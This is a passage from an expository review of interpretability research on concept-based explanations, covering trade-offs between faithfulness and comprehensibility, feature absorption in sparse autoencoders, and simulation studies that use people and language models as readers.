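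Unrestricted values also have an advantage unrelated to the named concepts. The concept scores could simply encode the class scores, as in Kumar and Ahuja's perfect explanation, and still be labelled with names such as "wardrobe". This is possible because the network's last layer is linear and each version of the model had more concepts than classes to explain, with 16 concepts for two classes or 32 for up to 20.

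Only the second term in UFO's formula, weighted by λ₂, ties a concept's scores to its labels. The researchers fixed λ₁ at 1, tried values of λ₂ between 0.005 and 1, and kept the one that explained the model best. They could therefore have selected a weak link between scores and labels because it improved faithfulness. They acknowledge that scores at the two less comprehensible levels may contain other information, perhaps including concepts that nobody labelled. Part of the apparent trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility may therefore arise because the scores for a concept such as "wardrobe" also measure other things.

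### Different settings, different concepts

The next table shows the three concepts with the largest weights for "bedroom" in the model with 365 classes.

| Concept values | Fitted to all scores | Fitted to predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | bed, building, pillow | cap, buffet, saucepan |
| Probabilities | bulletin board, counter, footbridge | counter, food, refrigerator |
| Unrestricted | wardrobe, pitcher, flag | clock, lamp, wardrobe |

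A concept can also count against a class. "Building" had a negative weight, so its presence made "bedroom" less likely.

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts for each class between every pair of settings. The median overlap was two concepts for the indoor/outdoor model and one for the others. If two explanations of the indoor/outdoor model had selected the same 16 concepts, their top tens would share at least four, so the settings changed which concepts were selected, not just how they were ranked.

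The comparison between levels of comprehensibility isn't a fair test, because the explanations started from different lists of concepts. The researchers first dropped rare concepts, which left 309. Then, separately for each level, they removed concepts that correlated strongly with one another, using people's labels for binary values and learned scores for the other two levels. They kept a concept only if its correlation with every concept already on the list was below a threshold that 10% of all pairs exceeded. On average, a concept exceeds that threshold with about 31 others, so keeping one could exclude many.

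"Bed" may have been among the excluded concepts. In the paper's examples, it is often one of the top three concepts at the binary level but never at the other two levels, even for bedrooms. If the lists for those levels left it out, its replacement by "wardrobe" is not evidence that faithfulness and comprehensibility require different concepts.

Comparisons within one level avoid this problem because both explanations start from the same list, but the concepts still changed. At the binary level, the two explanations of "bedroom" shared none of their top three concepts. Across all three levels and the five scenes in the paper's main comparison, explanations fitted to all scores and those fitted to the predicted class shared only 8 of 45 top-three concepts. Repeating the same setting from a different random start would show how much of this difference is due to chance, but Ramaswamy and colleagues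 do not report such a test.

The stricter form of faithfulness selected the stranger concepts in some cases but not in others. At the binary level, it selected road, building and person for "crosswalk", while the looser form selected step, floor and platform. With unrestricted values, the stricter form selected pitcher, computer screen and faucet for "kitchen", while the looser form selected the more obvious cabinet, refrigerator and windowpane.

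Some of the odd choices may come from ranking concepts by the size of their weights. A large weight on "saucepan" has little effect if hardly any photographs contain one.

On average, the concepts at the binary level occurred in more photographs, took up more of the image and were easier to predict from the network's activations. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain why they occurred in more photographs by the amount of information in a label. A concept present in half of all photographs provides one bit of information per photograph, while one present in 1% provides about 0.08 bits. The encoding meant to help readers can therefore favour common concepts over rare ones.

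A requirement unrelated to either term can also change the concepts. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, an older method, allows only positive weights. Its concepts for "bedroom" included headboard, pillow and eiderdown, whereas a comparable version of UFO used grandstand, coffee maker and doorframe. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this restriction to positive weights the main difference between the methods. Without it, an explanation can describe a bedroom by what it lacks. This may help to reproduce the class scores, but it is an unusual way to explain a bedroom.

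### A penalty for changing the predictions

FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, needs no labelled concepts. Like ICE and CRAFT, it approximates the activations A by a non-negative product UVᵀ of concept scores and directions, but it adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions. It minimises

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence compares the model's class probabilities p with the probabilities q that the model computes from the rebuilt activations. FACE adjusts U and V in turn, in small steps, and sets any negative entries to zero.

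The theoretical guarantee comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total difference between two sets of probabilities:

|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … ≤ √(2 · KL(p‖q))

The probability error that SURF uses is half of this total, so it is at most √(KL/2). For a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, FACE had a KL divergence of 0.220, which limits the average probability error to 0.33. The inequality applies to any method, and CRAFT's KL divergence of 0.240 gives a limit of 0.35. FACE lowers the limit by reducing the KL divergence directly. The limit applies only to the predictions and does not show that the network uses the concepts.

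Bhusal and colleagues compared the three methods, using 25 concepts for each, on images the network classified correctly. The images came from ten ImageNet classes, five classes of COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four face attributes from CelebA. The deletion score in the table is the area above the accuracy curve, so higher is better.

| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
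|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

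FACE had the lowest KL divergence and the highest deletion score on all three collections. ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately, but its concepts were the least faithful by deletion score.

On CelebA, FACE also reconstructed the activations more accurately than CRAFT. This is surprising because CRAFT minimises only reconstruction error, and the penalty that FACE adds should not make reconstruction more accurate. If both methods factorised the same activations, CRAFT's optimisation must have stopped short of the best solution, and part of FACE's advantage may come from better optimisation.

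Varying λ suggests that the penalty itself helps too. On ImageNet and COCO, a value of 0.00001 clearly improved the deletion and insertion scores, while values above about 1,000 sharply reduced them. On CelebA, the scores kept improving up to about 100,000. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to CelebA having only four classes, which makes the probabilities easier to match.

### The case for the less intuitive concept

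FACE ranked a rabbit's fur above its head. It also differed from the other methods on a classifier that recognises grey hair. CRAFT highlighted the hair, ICE the forehead and FACE other facial features.

Bhusal and colleagues defend such choices by arguing that training rewards a network for reducing its errors, whether or not it uses the features people would choose. If the network recognises grey hair by facial signs of age, it may fail on a young person with grey hair. An explanation that highlights the hair would look right and so hide this weakness.

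They also argue that activations alone do not determine a unique set of concepts. A method needs another criterion to choose between sets, and agreement with the model's predictions at least depends on how the model behaves.

This is a good reason not to reject a concept for being unexpected, but it does not prove that fur matters more than the head. The faithfulness scores are averages over several classes. Hiding either the fur or the head in rabbit photographs would test this case directly. The ranking can also depend on how a method divides the animal into concepts. Suppose the head adds 5 to the rabbit score and the fur adds 3. A method that treats the head as one concept ranks it first, but a method that splits it into ears, eyes and nose, which add 2, 2 and 1, ranks fur first for the same network.

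Fur is also no harder to recognise than a head, so the example shows that a more faithful method can contradict what people expect, but not that its concepts are harder to understand. Bhusal and colleagues did not run a study with people, and they say the penalty's effect on human understanding has not been explored.

### Concepts with gaps

Sparse autoencoders can produce concepts that look familiar but have unexpected exceptions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to the first letter of a word. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", which instead activated a feature that responds to variants of "short".

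The language model still represented that "short" begins with S. The direction of the "short" feature contained a small "starts with S" component. The feature was about five times as active on this word as the general feature would normally be, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the general feature would. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers took the S component out of the feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

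Chanin and colleagues use the term "feature absorption" for cases where a specific feature takes over part of a general one, and the general feature stops responding to the inputs that the specific one covers. A reader who sees only the strongest examples of the general feature would reasonably call it "starts with S" and miss the exceptions. This matters most when someone relies on a feature to detect every case of something, such as biased or deceptive behaviour.

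### Why sparsity creates the gaps

Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is a + b, because the word has both properties. Now suppose the autoencoder moves a share δ of the S direction into the "short" feature:

- The "starts with S" feature keeps the direction a, but its score on "short" falls from 1 to 1 − δ.
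- The "short" feature keeps its score of 1, but its direction becomes b + δa.

The rebuilt activation is

(1 − δ)a + (b + δa) = a + b

The reconstruction and the model's outputs are perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, but the two scores add up to 2 − δ. Training an autoencoder to keep the total of its scores low therefore favours δ = 1, where the general feature scores 0 on "short".

Absorption is caused by the sparsity objective combined with a hierarchy in which the specific property never occurs without the general one. Faithfulness alone does not cause it, because a measure of faithfulness cannot distinguish solutions with absorption from those without it. Researchers include the sparsity objective largely to make features easier to interpret, but sparsity is a proxy for comprehensibility, and in this case optimising it damages the concept.

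Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific direction could occur only with a more general one, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two directions. Absorption was weaker when the specific direction sometimes occurred alone or when the general one varied in strength. In those cases, the general feature often remained active, but only faintly.

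To measure absorption in real models, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise each first letter from the activations. They counted a word as absorbed if the classifier was right, all the autoencoder's main features for that letter were inactive, and a single other feature containing the letter's direction had by far the largest effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in autoencoders with more features or fewer active at a time. They consider their counts too low, because the criteria miss partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together.

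He and colleagues suggest that absorption may also explain why their larger autoencoders for Qwen3 preserved the model's predictions less consistently at some layers, but they did not measure absorption.

### Autoencoders that keep general concepts

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two related problems. In feature splitting, a general concept such as "punctuation mark" disappears and only specific ones such as "comma" and "question mark" remain. In feature composition, the autoencoder learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". Larger dictionaries make both problems worse. For example, in a dictionary of 300 features, the feature for female words responded to "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own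 feature.

Their solution is to train several nested dictionaries at once. The first few features must reconstruct the activation on their own, then so must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training objective adds up the reconstruction errors of all these groups. A general feature in the smallest group has to respond to "Lily" itself, because the specific feature for "Lily" belongs to a larger group and can't contribute to the smallest group's reconstruction.

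The example with "short" shows how this reduces absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains only the "starts with S" feature. On "short", it rebuilds (1 − δ)a and misses b + δa, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption now adds δ² to the error and lowers the sparsity penalty by cδ, where c is the penalty's weight. The total is lowest at δ = c/2. With c = 0.1, only 5% of the S direction moves into the "short" feature, whereas an ordinary autoencoder would move all of it.

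As Bussmann and colleagues expected, the ordinary autoencoder showed absorption on artificial activations, while the nested one recovered the true directions with little overlap. On Gemma-2-2B, nesting substantially reduced absorption and composition but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. The nested autoencoders also did well in tests that remove a concept and in tests where simple classifiers use their features to recognise labelled properties. The classifier result is stronger evidence, because both of SAEBench's removal tests did badly when Chanin later checked them against known answers. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not fully solve the problems of absorption and composition.

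*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) makes the hierarchy explicit. Features below the top level can have a parent, and a feature with a parent can be active only when the parent is. If "Lily" is a child of "female names", then "female names" must be active whenever "Lily" is. Partial absorption is still possible, because the parent may be only faintly active. The rule also protects only one general concept per feature, because each feature has at most one parent. "Short" could be a child of "starts with S" or of "adjective", but not of both.

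Two features can be active together without being related in meaning. In one of these autoencoders, a feature for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" was faintly active whenever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was. By the usual test, the political feature would count as a child of the time feature. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both features' directions to point towards the child's concept, which they locate with a linear classifier. Their method found substantially more pairs that passed both tests than earlier designs did, although some pairs in its tree still failed.

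A comparison on GPT-2 Small covered four designs: ordinary autoencoders, nested autoencoders, tree autoencoders, and a design based on an algorithm called matching pursuit. Tree autoencoders had about as little absorption as nested ones and reconstructed the activations better than both nested and ordinary ones. Their main drawback was that many of their features were never active. The matching pursuit design had the most accurate reconstruction, but it had more absorption and splitting than ordinary autoencoders, and its features had the lowest automated interpretability scores. Choosing by reconstruction alone would therefore have selected the least comprehensible features, but the tree design improved on ordinary autoencoders in both reconstruction and absorption.

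## Can readers predict the model from its concepts?

Concept-based explanations have so far made little difference to how well readers predict a model's outputs. In the human study in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, participants predicted correctly about 64% of the time with lists of concepts and 60% with example images. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues used language models as the readers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) and found that explanations usually improved predictions by only one to three percentage points. Most other studies with people measured whether participants recognised or liked the concepts, not whether they could make predictions with them.

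### What a simulation test measures

Simulatability is how accurately a reader predicts a model's outputs on new inputs after studying an explanation:

simulatability = (new inputs on which the reader's guess matches the model's output) / (all new inputs)

Asking readers to predict the model's output from its concepts tests both faithfulness and comprehensibility. Even careful readers will make wrong predictions if the concepts omit something the model uses, and a faithful explanation does not help readers who cannot tell what its concepts mean. Kumar and Ahuja's perfect explanation reproduces every class score, but nobody can look at a photograph and estimate its inner product with a list of 2,048 numbers. A poor result does not show which property is missing, so a separate reproduction score is still useful.

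Good results are harder to interpret, because readers can often predict a model without any explanation. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of photographs correctly and a person labels 95% correctly. If the person ignores the explanation and names what is in each picture, they will agree with the classifier on 85 to 95% of the photographs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Researchers need a comparison group that receives no explanation, because only the difference between the groups is evidence that the explanation helps. Including many inputs that the model gets wrong also helps, because knowing the right answer is then not enough to predict the model's output.

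The reader must not see an explanation of the test input itself, because a line such as "rabbit: fur +6, ears +3" would reveal the output.

An explanation that improves readers' predictions may still not describe how the model works. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, two variables are always equal, so a reader who learned the rule with the wrong variable would predict every output correctly. Readers' average accuracy on ordinary inputs, like a reproduction score, also gives little weight to rare concepts.

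### How many concepts a reader can use

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* reports a study of 125 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The explanations were weighted sums of the objects in a photograph. In one of the paper's examples, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", a window blind adds 0.7 and a sofa subtracts 1.3. Together, the three objects contribute 4.2 + 0.7 − 1.3 = 3.6. A reader who overlooks the bed gets −0.6 instead, so another scene may appear to have the highest score.

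Each participant saw ten photographs and, for each one, ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, while the web page added up the scores for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the model would predict. A separate group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people found | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
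|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example images could easily be due to chance. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so the difference has a standard error of about 7 points if the four groups were about equal in size.

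The researchers also calculated the concept groups' predictions from people's ticks, choosing the scene with the highest total. They used only photographs for which the correct ticks would lead to the model's output, so participants could score below 100% only by misidentifying concepts. The result measures how much accuracy people lose when they apply a correct explanation, but not how well they would do with an unfaithful one.

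After this task, participants saw a chart of how many of the model's predictions an explanation could account for with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose the version they preferred. The most common choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while only 6% chose 64. The researchers concluded that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, though some methods at the time used more than a thousand.

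The limit of 32 concepts is based on how well people recognized concepts and which explanations they preferred. Their predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody did the prediction task with more than 32, so the study does not show at what point extra concepts make predictions worse. The researchers expect that developers looking for faults would accept longer explanations than the general public would.

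Recognising a concept can be harder than recognising the scene it is meant to explain. An older method explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. When the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect these concepts, all five were harder to learn than "bathroom". They argue that a correct explanation must use concepts that are easy to learn, because otherwise the model is unlikely to have recognised the concepts first and inferred the scene from them. The argument is not conclusive, since a model could still use weak evidence for a screen door. But a reader who can recognise a bathroom more easily than its screen door has little reason to use the explanation.

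The concepts also depended on which labelled photographs the researchers used. For the same model's "hockey arena" class, one set of photographs produced the concepts grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while another produced plaything and road. A reader who learned the second list would struggle to predict the model's output on ordinary pictures of hockey arenas.

### Complete explanations with a part that readers cannot see

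Vielhaben and colleagues designed MCD so that the contributions of its concepts add up exactly to the model's class score, apart from the constant. MCD first clusters the activations of image regions so that each cluster lies close to its own subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. It then uses PCA to find those directions within each cluster. Each activation splits into one part per concept and a residual that is perpendicular to all the concepts. The class score splits in the same way, as in ICE's formula for the rabbit score.

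The contributions add up to the model's output for any set of concepts, even random ones, because the residual contains everything the concepts miss. The important measure is how much the concepts cover without the residual, which is what MCD's completeness score captures. Researchers calculate this score from the model's weights, not from a decoder's accuracy.

The residual doesn't correspond to a cluster of similar patches, so there are no typical examples to show a reader. Suppose three concepts contribute 4, 2 and 1 to a rabbit score of 10, and the residual contributes the other 3. The reader knows that 3 points are unexplained, but cannot estimate the residual for the next photograph.

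Subspaces also make prediction harder. MCD measures how strongly a concept is present by the length of its part of the activation, but that length does not determine how much the concept adds to the class score. Suppose a concept has two perpendicular directions, with weights 2 and 1. If one photograph's activation in these directions is (3, 4), its length is 5 and it adds 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 to the score. If another photograph's activation is (4, −3), its length is also 5, but it adds only 2 × 4 − 1 × 3 = 5. A reader who sees that the concept is equally strong in both photographs would expect it to have the same effect. Vielhaben and colleagues found that MCD needs considerably fewer concepts than other methods to reach a given completeness, but each concept can contain several such directions.

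*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a method meant to make these concepts recognisable. It keeps MCD's way of splitting up the activation but changes how concepts are found. MCD works with the squares of a grid, which often cut across objects. HU-MCD instead uses the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines that people had checked, to cut each image into objects and parts, and then clusters these segments.

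Grobrügge and colleagues tested the concepts on 41 people, who matched highlighted image regions to one of five groups of sample patches, much as in the ICE study. Participants also marked the concepts they could recognise and described each of these in one or two words. The researchers scored how similar the descriptions were using the angles between vectors that represent the words' meanings, with higher scores for more similar descriptions.

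| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable, with a description not used for another concept | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

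People could recognise about half of MCD's concepts but often could not tell them apart. Descriptions of two different MCD concepts were almost as similar as two people's descriptions of the same concept. HU-MCD's concepts were easier to match and more distinct.

Each participant matched five regions per method, giving 205 answers for each method, and the gap between HU-MCD and MCD is far too large to be due to chance. The percentages are less certain because participants could choose up to three groups and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%. Part of the improvement may also come from how HU-MCD presents a concept, since a clean outline of a wheel is easier to identify than a few blurred squares around it.

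Grobrügge and colleagues call the first row of these results "prediction accuracy", but participants predicted which concept a region belonged to, not the model's output. Making the concepts recognisable also didn't remove the residual. According to the supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, HU-MCD found 11 to 20 clusters for each of ten ImageNet classes, and completeness ranged from 0.65 for "airliner" to 0.79 for "police van". So 21% to 35% of what MCD's score measures lay outside the concepts readers could examine. As the SURF results showed, whether HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD depends on the test, so there is stronger evidence that its concepts are more recognisable than that they are more faithful.

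### Concepts that people or language models approve of

In the user study for FaCT, the image classifier whose outputs come from a sparse autoencoder's concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable concepts were on a five-point scale. For each concept, the volunteers saw the ten images that activated it most strongly, with the relevant pixels marked. The study covered 200 concepts from FaCT and 60 single units from the same kind of network without the autoencoder. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the single units, in both early and late layers.

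The researchers also tested whether marking the relevant pixels helped by showing some groups the images without marks. For early layers, the marks raised the average rating by about half a point. A concept that responds to upward curves gained 2.5 points, which makes sense because a shared curve is hard to spot in ten whole photographs. But the published comparison concentrates on concepts that people had rated 2.5 or lower without the marks. Some low ratings are due to chance, so a second group would probably have rated these concepts higher even without the marks.

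High ratings don't show that people have understood a concept correctly. In the ICE study, people gave confident but mistaken answers about PCA concepts.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) made comprehensibility part of training a text classifier in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, learns concepts without labels and records how strongly each word of a text belongs to each concept. It adds up these strengths over the text to get a score for each concept, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the concept scores.

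A language model then checks whether the concepts make sense. It sees the texts in which a concept is strongest and writes a summary, such as "good soundtrack" for film reviews. Another language model uses only the summary to highlight matching words in new texts. If the summary describes the concept well, the highlights S should match the classifier's own strengths A. The training therefore penalises

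average over concepts of (importance of the concept × ‖A − S‖²)

If the language model assigns no meaning to a concept, every entry of S becomes zero, which discourages the classifier from using that concept. Weighting by importance focuses training on the concepts that affect the output most.

On seven datasets, ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues also scored the concepts for meaning, distinctness and consistency. ECO-Concept averaged 0.68 for meaning, compared with 0.50 for a method based on NMF and 0.46 for ConceptSHAP, which chooses concepts for their completeness. ECO-Concept had the best result in 19 of the 21 comparisons.

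These results suggest that comprehensible concepts need not make a classifier less accurate, as long as the classifier learns them during training. But as with FaCT, the explanation describes a new model rather than an existing one. The highlighted words can also be less informative than they seem. The text encoder processes the whole review before the classifier assigns strengths, so the strength of "refreshing" can depend on words that aren't highlighted.

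Sun and colleagues also had people predict the model's outputs, and found that the harder-to-understand concepts from earlier methods reduced trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment on bail decisions showed that trust is a poor substitute for accurate prediction. The table lists what people did in the main studies so far.

| Study | What people did | What the task measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* | Ticked concepts, chose the model's likely output, chose a preferred length | Prediction, recognition and preference |
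| Sun and colleagues | Predicted the model's output | Prediction and trust |
| Grobrügge and colleagues | Matched regions to concepts and described the concepts | Recognition |
| Zhang and colleagues (ICE) | Matched regions to concepts | Recognition |
| Yeh and colleagues | Named the shape that patches shared | Recognition |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Rated concepts from 1 to 5 | Opinion |
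| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Decided whether to trust a model | Trust |

### Language models as readers

Comparing many explanation methods by simulation would take a very large number of participants, because a person who has studied one explanation of a model cannot start afresh with another. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues used language models as the readers instead. Each experiment has three phases:

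- In the initial phase, the reader learns what the task is. It may also receive a list of concepts with their importance for each class.
- In the learning phase, the reader may see 20 texts with the model's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each prediction.
- In the evaluation phase, the reader predicts the model's output on 20 new texts, without an explanation of those texts.

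The model had misclassified half of the 40 texts, so a reader always naming the correct class would match it on only about half of the new texts.

The models classified short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. Poché and colleagues usually presented a concept by listing the five words that activated it most. For one biography concept, the words were "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel", which leave little doubt about its meaning. The words for another concept included "paris", "mit", "france" and "vincent".

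The main reader was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Poché and colleagues report 24,560 experimental settings, although an appendix gives 23,360. The runs cost about seven dollars. To rank the methods, they compared each pair in matching settings, counted the one that won more often as the pair's winner, and ordered the methods by how many pairs each had won.

| What the reader saw | Rank for professions | Rank for IMDB film reviews | Rank over all settings |
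|---|---|---|---|
| NMF concepts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder concepts | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Concepts from independent component analysis | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Single units of the network | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| No explanation | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| PCA concepts | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| SVD concepts | 6 | 6 | 7 |

SVD, or singular value decomposition, works like PCA but does not subtract the average activation first. Over all settings, both PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation, although they rebuild activations more accurately than the other methods for a given number of directions. This fits the ICE study, in which PCA had the highest fidelity and the least recognisable concepts. Poché and colleagues suggest that the two methods do badly because they pack information about all the texts into as few directions as possible.

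However, the ranking depended on the task. No explanation ranked last for professions but second for film reviews. In a smaller comparison with GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, NMF again ranked first with every reader, but PCA ranked just above no explanation. The test of NMF was also restricted, because NMF needs activations without negative numbers, and Poché and colleagues had to retrain two of the models to meet this requirement.

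They then compared the ranking with eleven other metrics. Simulatability correlated positively with measures of faithfulness, such as completeness and the error in the model's outputs, and negatively with measures of complexity, such as the number of active concepts. Readers therefore did better with simple explanations that reproduced the model. These correlations are based on rankings of only a few methods, so they are better evidence for the direction of each relationship than for how much each property matters.

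A more serious limitation is that explanations did not improve readers' predictions when class names such as "surgeon" were visible. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly improved the predictions. Adding the concepts behind individual predictions did not help further if the reader already had the general list.

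Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models and people reached similar conclusions about explanations. They did not test people on their own task, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown people would rank the methods in the same order.

### How a reader can bypass the explanation

In 2026, a team with the same first author, Poché, repeated the experiment and examined these shortcuts more closely. They used six collections of texts, four newer or different readers, and 50 random selections of texts instead of five. Besides concepts, they tested explanations that mark important words and explanations in ordinary sentences.

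With class names visible, three of the four readers, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, did better with concepts, generally by one to three percentage points. Marked words helped only Qwen reliably, and written explanations helped none of them. The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every type of explanation. Many of the improvements were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the differences between datasets. ConSim's ranking could not show the size of the improvements because it counts only how often a method wins.

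Several results suggest that the readers mostly solved the original task:

- On several datasets, readers that knew only the task and the class names matched the model on more than 70% of texts. The half that the model had classified correctly can supply at most 50 of those points, so the readers must have repeated at least 40% of the model's mistakes without ever seeing its predictions.
- On the IMDB film reviews, readers that knew only the class names or also had a list of concepts gave the correct answer more than 90% of the time. No type of prompt brought agreement with the model above 53%.
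- A reader's predictions under any two types of prompt were the same for 77 to 90% of texts, even when one prompt contained explanations and the other did not.
- Telling readers to imitate another classifier, even where they disagreed with it, generally made their predictions less accurate.

The quality of the concepts also made surprisingly little difference. In one test, where the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" included words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's main concept included "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and it counted against "dentist". Readers still scored 0.712 on average with either method.

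The readers may still have made some use of the explanations. Their predictions improved most clearly on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge was less useful. Explanations may therefore help most when readers cannot already guess the answer.

Hiding the class names removes this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation whose concepts were just the class names, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. The reader can then recognise biographies of surgeons and answer "Class_0" without learning anything about how the model identifies them. With names hidden, this explanation beat every real method. It raised the average score by 13.8 percentage points over no explanation, and scored 2.2 points higher than the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder's gain was therefore about 11.6 points, some or all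 of which may have come from words that gave away the class. With names visible, the empty explanation changed the average score by only 0.2 points.

ConSim's broad ranking still held for the new models. Concepts from sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and a variant of NMF again ranked above no explanation, and PCA and SVD again ranked near the bottom. The sparse autoencoder ranked first, but the experiment did not test NMF itself because the new models had negative activations. Lists of activating words also did better than labels written by a language model, much as in the original experiment.

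But it is less clear what the ranking measures. The methods differed mostly on the prompts with hidden names, where a concept with the word "Dentistry" has an advantage because it identifies the class. That advantage suggests the concept is comprehensible, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful. With names visible, the sparse autoencoder still led each of the other methods, but only by 1.3 to 1.8 points.

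Both experiments also leave out the strongest readers. ConSim used models from 2024, and those in the 2026 experiment had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Poché and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models. A stronger reader might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at the original task, so it might still predict the model's answers by solving the task itself. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's mistakes, choosing tasks that readers cannot easily solve from general knowledge, and always including the empty explanation as a comparison.

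### Predicting a model and knowing when it is wrong

A reader who can predict every output of a model may still not be able to tell which outputs are mistakes. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish between understanding the correct answer f(x), the model's output g(x), and whether the two differ. Simulatability measures only how well a person understands the model's output.

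Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 defendants will reoffend and is right about 900. A reader with a perfect explanation of the model could predict all 1,000 outputs, but couldn't tell which 100 were wrong without other knowledge of reoffending.

Chen and colleagues state this limit in two theorems about a person who has no relevant knowledge of the task. The first is that an explanation derived from the model can improve the person's predictions of the model's output. The second is that, once the person has seen the output, such an explanation cannot improve their judgement of what the correct answer is or whether the model is wrong.

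An explanation depends only on the model and the input, so it adds no information about the correct answer beyond what they already provide. Chen and colleagues also assume that the model's output is the best answer the model can give, so the explanation cannot reveal a better one. A person using the model therefore cannot outperform the model alone unless the person contributes some knowledge.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts articles by topic but understands no human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of letters leads the model to answer "sports", but it still can't tell whether the article is about sports.

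People usually know something about the task, and an explanation can help them use that knowledge. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe a photograph of basketball that FaCT labelled "volleyball". According to the explanation, a ball, jerseys and bare limbs had all contributed to both classes. Readers who know that the photograph shows basketball can see from this why the model confused the two. Without that knowledge, they could not infer the mistake from the concepts, because these fit both sports.

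Readers' background knowledge can also mislead them. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as important. All the fake reviews in the dataset were about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a review tend to name the city because they cannot mention a particular street. Most people would dismiss the word as irrelevant, and a reader who therefore distrusted every prediction that relied on it would reject some correct ones.

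In experiments where the researchers controlled both the predictions and the explanations, participants agreed with the model more often when they could not apply their own knowledge, and also when the explanation matched what they already believed. The second result is a reason for caution with comprehensible concepts, since a familiar explanation can make people accept a prediction whether or not it is right. Chen and colleagues note that these experiments support their account but do not test the theorems directly.

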